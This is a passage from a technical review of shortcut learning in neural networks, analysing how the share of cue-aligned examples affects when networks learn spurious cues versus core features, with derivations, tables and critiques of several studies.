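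Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold partly explains why the cue had little effect on convergence time in their experiments until p reached about 0.8. For a four-input cue, though, the calculated threshold is far lower than 0.8, so a cue can take the lead at values of p where it causes little delay. The calculation also covers only the first gradient step with unlimited data. To prove that the network then goes on to learn the cue, they rely on a procedure that trains the layers one after the other, which differs from ordinary training. (LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem on the XOR task, where the core feature is the parity of two inputs, follows the order further into training.)

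The order of learning is also often less distinct than it is with parities. Qiu and colleagues ran the same experiment with staircase functions, which depend on the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn these one term at a time, and learning each term helps it learn the next. With a cue of degree 7, a core feature of degree 14 and p = 0.9, the network learned both at once, without a separate shortcut phase.

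### Eigenvalues and the speed of learning

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse the whole course of training instead of just its start. They use squared error in place of cross-entropy, which makes the equations linear. The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs across the training set that the network learns independently of the other patterns, at a speed set by its eigenvalue:

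remaining error along an eigenvector = starting error × exp(−learning rate × eigenvalue × time)

To relate the eigenvalues to p, they consider a linear network, whose kernel is proportional to the dot product x · x′. They assume that the inputs form Gaussian clusters. Cluster k has a weight πₖ (its share of the data), a mean μₖ and a variance, and the clusters of aligned examples together have far more weight than the clusters of conflicting ones. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the eigenvalues. If the means are at right angles to each other, the result for cluster k is

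eigenvalue = average variance + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

Proposition 3.2 gives the size of the weight that the fully trained network puts on the same direction:

final weight = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (average variance + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

Suppose 95% of the examples are aligned and lie around a mean of length 1, while the other 5% are conflicting and lie around a perpendicular mean of the same length. (With two classes, each cluster splits into a positive and a negative half, but the result is the same.) If the average variance is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the aligned direction seven times as fast as the perpendicular one. At a learning rate of η, removing 99% of the error takes a time of about 4.4/η for the aligned examples and 31/η for the conflicting ones.

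The final weights are about 0.90 and 0.33, so a difference remains however long training lasts. If every cluster has a variance of 0.1, the trained model classifies more than 99% of aligned examples correctly but only about 86% of conflicting ones. With no variance, both final weights would be 1.

In this example, both means have the same length, so the aligned direction is learned first only because aligned examples are more common. That seems to contradict Fazla and Hashemi, whose condition rules out a cue being learned first when it is only as strong as the core feature. The results differ because aligned and conflicting inputs in the cluster example lie at right angles, so learning one kind doesn't help the network learn the other. Sevens share a shape whether they appear in the sevens' colour or the threes' colour, so what the network learns from one kind can apply to the other.

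We can add this overlap by giving every example a core component and a cue component, each of length 1, with the cue component pointing the other way on conflicting examples. At p = 0.95 and with the same variance, Proposition 3.1 gives eigenvalues of 2.0 for "core and cue together" and 0.2 for "core minus cue". The core weight grows slightly faster than the cue weight at first, as the strength condition predicts. But the network learns an almost even blend of the two, and it learns to separate them ten times more slowly than it learns the blend.

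### Availability and predictability in image datasets

For real datasets, Lim and colleagues define two measures of a candidate labelling g, which assigns +1 or −1 to each image. *Predictability* is the average of y × g. Under this definition a cue with aligned share p has a predictability of 2p − 1, although the paper's list gives 0.950 for a Colored-MNIST cue with p = 0.95, which is p itself. *Availability* measures how well g lines up with the kernel's top eigenvectors:

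availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. High availability means that the network can fit the labelling quickly. Hermann and colleagues set the corresponding properties directly in synthetic data.

In a version of MNIST with a white patch in the corner as the cue, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. It also rose with p, the rate at which the cue agreed with the label, because examples that share a cue and a label reinforce each other. So p affects availability as well as predictability.

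On Waterbirds and CelebA (here with blond hair as the label and gender as the main cue), a pretrained ResNet-18 had higher availability for the shortcut labelling than for the true one. After 1,000 updates with squared error, the gap was 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.026 on CelebA, compared with 0.083 on two-class Colored-MNIST. The evidence from photographs is weaker than it sounds, partly because with cross-entropy loss the reported spread across five runs on Waterbirds was 0.045, three times the gap of 0.015. Lim and colleagues also chose each shortcut labelling by looking at what the trained network predicted for most images in each group, which partly guarantees the finding that the network learned it. On Waterbirds, this labelling counts an image as a waterbird only if the bird is a waterbird *and* the background is water, so it combines the cue with the core feature.

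Fazla and Hashemi separated the features more directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and every few epochs measured its average logits on whole images, on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. The logits for backgrounds levelled off much sooner than those for birds. This fits the prediction that the model learns the background first, but the result covers only landbirds on land, the largest aligned group, and the model may score cut-out birds weakly because they are unfamiliar inputs.

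### Does the preference for large margins make reliance last?

Learning the shortcut first matters more because the network often keeps using it, even when the core feature determines the label exactly and a model could reach zero loss without the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigate why this happens in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*.

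In one simulation, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples. Each input had a cue scaled up to ±10, a core feature of ±1 that always matched the label, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The cue matched the label in 90% of training examples (p = 0.9) and in 10% of examples in a reversed test (q = 0.1). After 50,000 epochs the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but it scored under 40% on the reversed test. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the cue matched the label and 30% of those where it didn't.

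Puli and colleagues trace this to margins. The *margin* of an example is y·h(x), which is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the cue is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect on the score as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The model can therefore fit the aligned examples with a small weight on the cue. It can fit the few conflicting examples using their random noise, which doesn't help on new data.

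They prove in Theorem 1 that the max-margin model depends more on the cue than on the core feature if conflicting examples are few, the cue is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it is unclear whether the simulation, which has about 100 conflicting examples, meets its conditions.

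By Theorem 2, a model with fewer weights than training examples must use only the core feature if *every* example has exactly the same margin. This is because a model that uses the cue has larger margins on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that rise again once a margin gets too large, and report less reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

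Lim and colleagues dispute that large margins are the main cause. To discourage large margins, they add a penalty on the squared logit to the cross-entropy loss. As the penalty gets stronger, the relative weights of the features approach those of a model trained with squared error, which still favours the directions with more data (Proposition 3.2). On two-class Colored-MNIST at p = 0.95, balanced test accuracy was about 92% with cross-entropy, squared error and the margin penalty. The same kind of network scored over 98% on ordinary MNIST. They tried only one penalty strength in the Colored-MNIST runs, so better tuning might have helped.

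The two results are compatible because they concern different data. Puli and colleagues use data in which the core feature has no noise. A linear model can therefore give every example a margin of exactly 1, and squared error would then pick the solution that uses only the core feature. Lim and colleagues assume variance within each cluster, which makes the core feature a noisy guide to the label, so also using the cue, a second noisy guide, reduces the average error. In the example above with overlapping components, the best linear model under squared error has a weight of 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the cue, whereas with no variance the weights would be 1 and 0.

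Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find that a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small, is another source of lasting reliance on the cue. In their linear model, the label depends only on the core feature and random noise. They measure reliance by swapping in an unrelated core feature and checking whether the output still follows the original label. Without the penalty, ordinary least squares has zero reliance on average when there are more examples than input dimensions. The penalty that gives the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance still rises with the penalty, so tuning on such data favours some use of the cue. The penalty works much like the variance in Proposition 3.2, since both shrink the weights most in directions where the data vary least.

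A preference for large margins is therefore enough to make a model keep relying on the shortcut, but a model can also do so without that preference. In photographs, the core feature is rarely free of noise because birds can be small, blurred or partly hidden. Controlling margins may therefore reduce reliance on the background in photographs, but it probably won't remove it.

### When the network learns the core feature first

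If the core feature is at least as strong as the cue, the shortcut cannot start faster at any value of p, because 2p − 1 is never more than 1. This fits the near-perfect accuracy that Nam and colleagues found when colour was the target and digit shape the cue. If the cue is stronger, the core feature still starts faster as long as p is below ½ × (1 + β_c/β_s).

Pretraining can change the strengths before training on the task begins. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on images in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, the shortcut labelling was more available and the network relied on it. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true labels were more available throughout training, and the network relied more on the animal than on its colour. Qiu and colleagues also trained pretrained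 networks on images that paired a vehicle with a digit or a piece of clothing, and the networks' correlation with the cue stayed low throughout. A value of p that makes a randomly initialised network learn the shortcut first may therefore not do so in a pretrained one.

Sometimes the network uses neither feature at first. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. At first it classified every image as a landbird, which is correct for 78% of the data. During this phase, its predictions agreed more with the true labels than with the backgrounds, and the true labels also had higher availability. By the end of training, its predictions followed the background more closely.

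## How a learned shortcut slows the intended task

Once a network has learned the cue, it gets most training examples right without using the core feature, so these examples produce small gradients and the network learns little more from them. Examples where the cue conflicts with the label still produce large gradients, but there are few of them. Qiu and colleagues derive how much of the gradient remains for learning the core feature. With two balanced classes, this amount depends only on p.

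### The gradient that remains

Suppose one part of the network has learned the cue as well as possible, while the rest still outputs roughly zero. The model then outputs the cue-only logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and assigns probability p to the label the cue indicates. The slope, one minus the probability of the correct label, is therefore 1 − p on an aligned example and p on a conflicting one.

Both kinds of example push the core feature's score towards the correct label, so their contributions add up:

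signal for the core feature = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

With no correlation there is no shortcut to learn, and the slope is ½ on every example at the start. The ratio of the two signals is

2p(1 − p) / ½ = 4p(1 − p)

In a batch of 100 examples at p = 0.95, the 95 aligned examples contribute 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and the 5 conflicting ones contribute 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. The total is 9.5, compared with 50 when there is no shortcut.

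| p | Cue-only logit | Signal for the core feature, 2p(1 − p) | Ratio to training without a shortcut, 4p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 0.04 |

The ratio hardly changes up to p = 0.6 and then falls faster and faster. Near p = 1 it is roughly 4(1 − p), so halving the number of conflicting examples halves the signal.

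Aligned and conflicting examples contribute equally at every value of p because the larger group has the smaller slope. The gradient for the unused part of the network therefore has the same direction as on balanced data and differs only in length. For the cue's own score, the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel, so the score does not change.

The reduction is larger with more classes. For ten classes and ten colours, as in Colored-MNIST, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.11 at p = 0.95 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. An untrained ten-class network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, so the slope starts larger and can fall further.

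### Why the ratio doesn't predict training time

The ratio applies only at the moment when the network has fully learned the cue but has not learned the core feature at all. If it held throughout training and the number of steps were inversely proportional to it, a two-class network would need 5.3 times as many steps at p = 0.95 and 25 times as many at p = 0.99.

The signal starts at ½ for every value of p and falls to 2p(1 − p) as the network learns the cue. The ratio doesn't depend on how easy the cue is to learn, but the signal starts to fall sooner when the cue is easier. A network that learns the cue within a few steps trains on the weaker signal almost from the start.

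The reduction also eases later. Qiu and colleagues extend the formula to a network that has partly learned the core feature and gives it a score of c on every example. If m is the cue score that minimises the loss for that value of c, then

ratio = 2p × (1 − σ(m + c)) / (1 − σ(c))

At c = 0, the ratio equals 4p(1 − p). Solving for m shows that as c grows, the ratio rises towards 2√(p(1 − p)), the square root of its starting value. At p = 0.95, it starts at 0.19, reaches 0.38 once the core feature alone would give the correct label a probability of 0.9, and levels off at 0.44. At p = 0.99, it rises from 0.04 to 0.20. So the slowdown is greatest while the network has learned little about the core feature.

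The cue score falls during this period, but not to zero. Qiu and colleagues write that the best cue score goes to zero as the core score grows without limit, but minimising their loss at a fixed core score gives a limit of half the starting value. At p = 0.95, the cue score would fall from 2.94 to 1.47. A nonzero limit fits their experiments on parity functions, in which they could still decode the cue from the network long after it had learned the core feature when p was high. At p around 0.6, the cue partly faded.

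The derivation also assumes that separate parts of the network learn the two features. In the parity and staircase experiments at p = 0.9, nearly all the neurons that had learned the cue kept responding to it, while other neurons gradually learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain why. If each of a neuron's weights on the cue inputs is larger than all its weights on the core inputs put together, the gradient on those core weights is zero (assuming again that every example has the same core score). Such a neuron can't switch to the intended task, so in a small network the shortcut may take up neurons needed to learn the core feature.

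### Gradient starvation

The idea that one feature can use up the gradient another feature needs is older than this formula. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called it *gradient starvation*. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction f also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. (They write λ for this fraction, which is the coverage of the second feature and has nothing to do with p.)

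Suppose that training stops once the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, they prove that

score from the second feature alone ≤ f × log((1 − δ)/δ)

The logarithm is the first feature's score at that point. A feature with 10% coverage therefore gets at most a tenth of the common feature's score. When the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature, it can be at most 72% confident about an example with only the rarer one. More training raises the lower figure very slowly, because the slope shrinks as confidence grows.

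Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. It scored 100% on test images altered the same way and 43.2% on the original test images. They conclude that learning to use brightness had kept the network from learning all the other features. The network certainly relied on brightness, but it may still have represented some features of the animals, and the original images had brightness levels unlike those in training.

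*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines starvation for networks in the neural-tangent-kernel limit. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay when two features differ in strength and are slightly coupled in the training examples. The theorem describes the network at the end of training, so it doesn't give the length of any delay in learning the second feature.

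In an experiment from the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting them slightly left a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, which was enough to make the network rely almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

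Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which the paper calls *spectral decoupling*, did bring it back. The penalty keeps the network from becoming extremely confident, so examples it already classifies correctly still produce some gradient. The same kind of penalty made little difference on Colored-MNIST when Lim and colleagues tried it.

Examples that conflict with the cue limit starvation. In the 2018 analysis, no example contradicts the common feature, so the network's confidence in it can keep growing and the signal left for other features tends to zero. When p is below 1, the conflicting examples stop the cue's score at log(p/(1 − p)), leaving a signal of 2p(1 − p) for the core feature. As p approaches 1, this signal tends to zero and starvation becomes complete, as in the 2018 analysis.

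### XOR with a linear shortcut

Qiu and colleagues assume that the network has already learned the cue, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training from the first step, on a task simple enough to analyse. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the cue, which equals the label in a fraction p of the examples, and the remaining d − 3 values are random.

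The network has one hidden layer, and its input and output weights train together on fresh batches with cross-entropy loss. A neuron with input weights w and output weight a adds a × max(0, w·x) to the logit. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR, one for each combination of the first two values. For each neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar track the *cue weight*, which is its weight on the third input, and the *signal weight*, which measures how far w points in a direction useful for XOR.

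**Phase Ia** is very short, about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. Each neuron's output weight keeps its initial sign, and the gradient pushes the neuron's cue weight towards that sign. Cue weights that started with the opposite sign cross zero, after which every neuron helps predict the label from the cue.

Phase Ib lasts about log(log d)/η steps. The gradients on the cue weight and the output weight are each proportional to the other weight, so both weights grow exponentially, at a rate of roughly η(p − ½) per step. The signal weight can also grow exponentially, but its initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. A neuron learns XOR only from examples near its switching point, where the first two values decide whether it is active, and the random inputs make such examples rare. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions almost always follow the cue.

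**Phase II** takes up most of the training. If g is the average margin on aligned examples, the cue weight changes at each step by about

η × cue weight × (p − σ(g))

While g is small, σ(g) is close to ½ and growth stays exponential. As g increases, the bracketed term shrinks and growth slows, so the cue weight follows an S-shaped curve. The term reaches zero at g = log(p/(1 − p)), the same cue-only logit as before.

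In Phase II, the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature, which in Phase I had only lagged behind. The signal weight almost stops growing. Aligned examples have a margin of about g, so the slope of their loss is roughly e^(−g). Conflicting examples have a margin of about −g and a large slope, but in the theorem they are too rare to matter. The large cue weight also moves most inputs away from the switching points where a neuron could learn XOR.

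### What the theorem covers

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main result, Theorem 3.2, combines these phases. If the starting weights are small, then after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on aligned examples and at most d^(−C) on conflicting ones, where C is a large constant. These bounds hold with probability at least 1 − d^(−C). An earlier analysis showed that this many steps is enough to learn XOR when there is no cue. The comparison is not exact because the new theorem requires larger batches, but more data per step should have made XOR easier to learn.

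The theorem requires the conflicting share, 1 − p, to be much smaller than 1/log d, so this share must shrink to zero as the input length d grows. Only Phase II uses this condition. By the end of the analysed period, g has reached about log(log d), and the slope on aligned examples is about 1/log d. If conflicting examples were more common than that, the cue weight would already have stopped growing. The analysed period therefore ends while the shortcut is still gaining strength, before the core feature might catch up. Because the condition is asymptotic, it doesn't give a value of p above which a network with, say, 100 inputs would behave this way.

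The simulations cover ordinary values of p. In one run with 100 inputs, ten neurons, a learning rate of 0.05 and p = 0.9, the cue weight rose steeply and then levelled off, while the signal weight stayed small throughout the training shown. In runs with enough conflicting examples, the cue weight rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The network developed separate groups of neurons for the two features, as Qiu and colleagues had found, and the XOR group was larger when conflicting examples were more common. The margin on conflicting examples eventually became positive, but the network never fully unlearned the cue.

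LaBonte and Muthukumar explain the fall by the cue weight overshooting the point where the bracket is zero, which makes the bracket negative. (Large learning rates may help in a similar way.)

### When the core feature overtakes the shortcut

For constant p, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a single representative neuron. They assume that its output weight always has the same size as its cue weight, and that steps are small enough to treat training as continuous. The cue weight then settles at √m, where m = log(p/(1 − p)). From that point, if we ignore the effect of the growing signal on the margins, the signal weight grows exponentially at a rate of

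R = 2p(1 − p) × m

The first factor is the signal that the shortcut leaves for the core feature. The second is the squared output weight, which makes the neuron learn faster when it is large. By Lemma 5.1, the signal weight catches up with the cue weight at time

τ* = log(√m / starting signal weight) / R

Time is measured here as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At the crossing, the margin on conflicting examples changes from negative to positive, so the neuron starts to classify them correctly. With a starting signal weight of 0.01, the formula gives:

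| p | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 12.7 | 254 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 10.7 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 12.6 | 253 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 18.4 | 368 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 59.0 | 1,180 |

The crossing time rises steeply as p approaches 1. It increases by about six units from p = 0.9 to 0.95 and by 41 from 0.95 to 0.99, and it reaches about 404 at p = 0.999. The rise is less steep than the fall in 2p(1 − p) alone would produce, because a stronger correlation also produces a larger output weight.

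The formula gives misleading results at the low-p end of the table. The crossing takes longer at p = 0.7 than at 0.8, and at p = 0.6 the formula gives 21.3, more than at p = 0.95, although the shortcut barely reduces the signal at p = 0.6. This happens because the output weight is tied to the cue weight. As p approaches 0.5, the cue weight settles closer to zero and the output weight shrinks with it, so the neuron can't learn XOR. A real network would still learn XOR at p = 0.5. The lemma therefore provides no baseline without a shortcut, and ratios between the table's entries don't give the delay relative to such a baseline.

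The times also depend on the starting weights. Making the initial signal ten times smaller adds 8.2 units at p = 0.95 and 25.3 at p = 0.99. The cue weight also takes roughly log(√m / starting cue weight)/(p − ½) units to reach its settled value. If it too starts at 0.01, this adds about 12.5 units at p = 0.9 and 11.0 at p = 0.99. A stronger correlation slightly shortens this first stage of training but greatly lengthens the second. The total time at p = 0.99 is about 2.8 times that at p = 0.9, compared with 4.7 times for the second stage alone.

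The feedback from the signal matters only close to the crossing, so ignoring it has little effect. Modeling a single neuron is a more serious simplification, because different neurons learned the two features in the simulations, and the signal didn't have to overtake the cue inside any one neuron. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a proof for the whole network as an open problem. The steep rise near p = 1 is the part of the result most likely to hold there, because it comes from the same expression, 2p(1 − p), as in the simpler derivation.

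### Slow learning without interference

A core feature can also lag far behind a shortcut without the shortcut slowing it down. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) derive how a linear model trained with squared error learns from two clusters of points, scattered randomly around centres on opposite sides of the origin. The labels follow a linear rule tilted slightly towards the line joining the centres, so one cluster has mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative. Cluster membership is therefore a shortcut.

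For clusters of equal size and equal variance, the solution has two time constants:

- shortcut: 1 / (η(v + Δ))
- core feature: 1 / (ηΔ)

Here v is the squared distance of each centre from the origin, Δ is the variance, and η is twice the learning rate in the paper's notation. Time is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. In the paper's example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the cluster alone predicts 90% of the labels. The time constants are about 0.12 and 20, so the model learns the shortcut about 160 times faster. It first aligns almost perfectly with the direction between the clusters, and later turns towards the true rule.

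Neither time constant depends on p. Tilting the rule further towards the line between the centres raises p by relabelling some points without moving any, and for a linear model with squared error the learning speeds depend only on the positions of the points. The tilt changes how much the model has to learn along each direction, so p can still affect when accuracy crosses a threshold. But this analysis doesn't support the claim that a stronger correlation lowers the rate at which the model learns the core feature.

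This result differs from Qiu and colleagues' because the two features are related differently. In the cluster model, the part of the rule that the shortcut can't supply depends on random variation independent of the cluster, so learning the shortcut removes none of that part's signal. In Colored-MNIST, digit shape and colour are correlated in the training images, so a network that has learned colour already accounts for much of what shape would explain. The loss function isn't the cause, because if we repeat their calculation with squared error, the cue-only model outputs 2p − 1 in favour of the cue's label, and the remaining signal for the core feature is again 4p(1 − p) times its original value.

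A plot in which the shortcut rises early and the core feature rises late is therefore consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them requires a baseline run without the correlation.

Jain and colleagues also let the groups differ in size, variance and labelling rule, and found that the group with the lower error can change during training. Error is lower at first on the larger group with the lower variance, whose shortcut is more consistent, then on the group with the higher variance, and finally on the group with the better combination of size and variance. In a test on MNIST, a two-layer network had to detect whether digits were rotated. The digits 0–4 made up 10% of the data but had five times the contrast of the digits 5–9. The network did better on the small, high-contrast group early in training and on the large group later.

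In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing the groups' relative sizes had almost no effect on the error curves until late in training. Comparing the groups at a single checkpoint can therefore put them in the wrong order, and a short run can miss the effect of their relative sizes.

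## What experiments show as the aligned share rises

In most experiments, raising the aligned share p delays learning of the intended task, and the delays are largest when p is close to 1. Their size depends on the task, the network and the amount of data. In one set of experiments, a stronger correlation helped.

### Convergence time on Boolean data

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay directly, using data in which they could set p and the complexity of each feature separately. Each parity input has 20 values. In a typical setting, the core feature is the product of ten values, the cue is the product of four others, and the remaining six are noise.

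They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, using batches of 64 and drawing new examples at every step. Each epoch was 10,000 examples, or about 156 steps. They counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95, which means 97.5% accuracy on balanced inputs, and repeated each setting 30 times.

The count barely changed until p reached about 0.8 and rose steeply after that. Even at p = 0.99, where an epoch contains only about 100 conflicting examples, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

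When p was above 0.9, much of the extra time came late in training. The core correlation still jumped suddenly, as it usually does with parities, but then climbed the rest of the way much more slowly. The measured delay therefore depends partly on the strict threshold, and a lower one would probably have shortened it.

### Simple and complex shortcuts

Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even cues nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning compared with no correlation. This slowdown is surprising, because a cue that is hard to learn should leave the core feature's gradient intact for longer. Results varied widely between runs when both p and the cue's complexity were high, so the averages for those settings are less certain.

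With staircase functions, which a network can learn term by term, results were consistent across runs and the extra delay from simpler cues was clearer. Qiu and colleagues also tried a difficult staircase task with a core feature of degree 14, a cue of degree 10 and a fixed set of 60,000 examples. At p = 0.9, the final core correlation was 0.56 (78% balanced accuracy), compared with 0.76 (88%) when the features were uncorrelated.

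The loss was larger in an experiment on images that joined a picture of a cat or dog to a picture of a truck or car. The task was to name the animal, and the vehicle agreed with it at p = 0.95. This spurious correlation lowered the core correlation from 0.70 to about 0.38, and balanced accuracy from 85% to 69%. Vehicles are harder to recognise than a patch of colour, so a shortcut doesn't have to be very easy to do harm.

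### Is there really a threshold at 0.8?

The flat stretch up to p = 0.8 could reflect either a threshold or a smooth curve that rises slowly at first. If training time were inversely proportional to the gradient factor 4p(1 − p), it would be 4% longer at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.5, 19% longer at 0.7, 56% longer at 0.8 and 2.8 times as long at 0.9. Differences between runs could easily hide the first two increases.

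Qiu and colleagues attribute the threshold partly to the starting gradients of the two features and partly to how hard it is to undo the cue neurons when p is high.

Varying the cue's complexity could test whether starting gradients cause the steep rise. If they do, the rise should begin at a higher p for more complex cues, since the calculated threshold is about 0.52 for a four-input cue and 0.82 for an eight-input one. The factor 4p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the cue's complexity, so a rise near 0.8 for every cue would favour the smooth curve. The single-neuron formula from LaBonte and Muthukumar also rises steeply near p = 1 without a threshold.

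### A linear network that stalls

An earlier experiment shows no flat stretch. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, trained networks on inputs that each paired a symbol from a list of 50, 100 or 500 with a two-valued cue. Even-numbered symbols belong to one class and odd-numbered symbols to the other, so the network must learn each symbol's class separately. The cue always gives the right class for symbols near either end of the list, but is random for those in the middle. Widening the middle range lowers p.

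The networks were linear, with one, two or three layers. Extra layers change how a linear network learns, but not what it can compute. Chiang drew new examples for every batch and counted iterations until a network classified every possible input correctly at five checks in a row, 25 iterations apart. Before that, the networks tended to stall at an accuracy of p, the accuracy from using the cue alone.

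The table shows average counts over 25 runs with 100 symbols. The multiples in brackets are relative to the count at p = 0.5.

| p | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Slowdown predicted by 1/(4p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 330 | 156 | 128 | 1× |
| 0.75 | 1,952 (5.9×) | 428 (2.7×) | 214 (1.7×) | 1.3× |
| 0.90 | 3,789 (11.5×) | 677 (4.3×) | 317 (2.5×) | 2.8× |
| 0.96 | 5,466 (16.6×) | 945 (6.1×) | 431 (3.4×) | 6.5× |

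The one-layer network already takes almost six times as long at p = 0.75. But its count grows by only 44% between p = 0.90 and 0.96, while the factor predicts more than a doubling. With 500 symbols, the one-layer count rises from 576 at p = 0.5 to 11,127 at p = 0.96.

The mismatch makes sense because this shortcut doesn't weaken the average gradient for symbols in the middle range, where the cue is right half the time. If the cue contributes a score of m, the slope of the loss is 1 − σ(m) when the cue is right and σ(m) when it is wrong. These average ½, the same as without a shortcut. But the symbol's own score must exceed m before the network can overrule a wrong cue, and m increases with p.

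If that is the main obstacle, the extra iterations should be proportional to the cue-only logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10, 2.20 and 3.18 at the three higher values of p. The one-layer network in the table takes 1,622, 3,459 and 5,136 extra iterations, or between 1,476 and 1,616 per unit of logit. The two-layer network takes between 237 and 248 per unit. The three-layer network fits this prediction less closely.

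A shortcut can therefore delay the intended task both by weakening the gradient and by giving the core feature a larger score to overcome. Both effects apply to the parity data, where the core feature must outweigh the cue on nearly every conflicting example to pass the 97.5% threshold. This may be why the last part of training was so slow above p = 0.9.

### Separate neurons for the two features

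Qiu and colleagues found that the division between cue neurons and core neurons also appears in a four-layer network trained on staircase functions. Neurons of each type took their input mainly from neurons of the same type in the layer below.

They argue that image networks split in a similar way. To test this, they refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, then counted the neurons with large weights each time. On Waterbirds they found 135 neurons for the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in both sets. On CelebA, the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in both.

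These small overlaps are about what chance would produce. The networks had 1,622 and 1,449 active neurons before refitting. Two sets of the same sizes drawn at random from these neurons would share about 6 on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA. A linear classifier can read the two features from mostly different neurons, but this doesn't show that training pushed the features apart. The Boolean evidence is stronger because researchers can trace each neuron's weights to particular inputs.

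### Whether the network forgets the shortcut

The parity networks partly lost the cue at p around 0.6 but kept it at high p, even with long training and a penalty on large weights. The total weight of the cue neurons followed the same pattern. In both cases, the networks stopped getting better at the cue at about the time their predictions began to follow the core feature more closely than the cue.

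A network can pass a balanced test and still contain a working shortcut. In Chiang's linear networks without pretraining, the cue weights were still larger than the average symbol weight when accuracy reached 100%. The cue does no harm while the core feature outweighs it, but it might decide the answer when the core feature is hard to read.

A plateau at accuracy p is a sign of a shortcut in some tasks, but its absence doesn't rule one out. With the staircase functions, for example, the network learned both features at once. (Methods that search for conflicting examples early in training run into trouble in such cases.)

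### Limited data and memorisation

The size of a fixed training set partly determines whether the delay becomes permanent. At p = 0.99, a set of 1,000 examples contains 10 conflicting ones, which a network can easily memorise. A set of a million contains 10,000, and learning the core feature may be easier than memorising them all.

In Qiu and colleagues' runs with 20,000 parity examples, many networks finished with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, high values of p still made the final networks much worse at the intended task.

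In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested the role of memorisation by training models with and without the information that makes it possible. The core feature fully determined the label, and the cue had p = 0.9 and was scaled up to make it easier to learn. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the cue first, then moved its decision boundary towards the core feature and classified both aligned and conflicting test examples correctly.

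In the other version, each input also had its own random noise, as in the simulation by Puli and colleagues. The model again learned the cue first, but then used the noise to fit the conflicting training examples and failed on new ones. Since p was the same in both versions, whether a delay ends must depend on more than p.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proposes that training a large model favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A model that follows the spurious cue has to memorise the examples that conflict with it, while a model that follows the core feature has to memorise those in which that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. For instance, if the background were always clear but 3% of the birds were unrecognisable, following the background would require less memorisation once the aligned share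 p exceeded 0.97.

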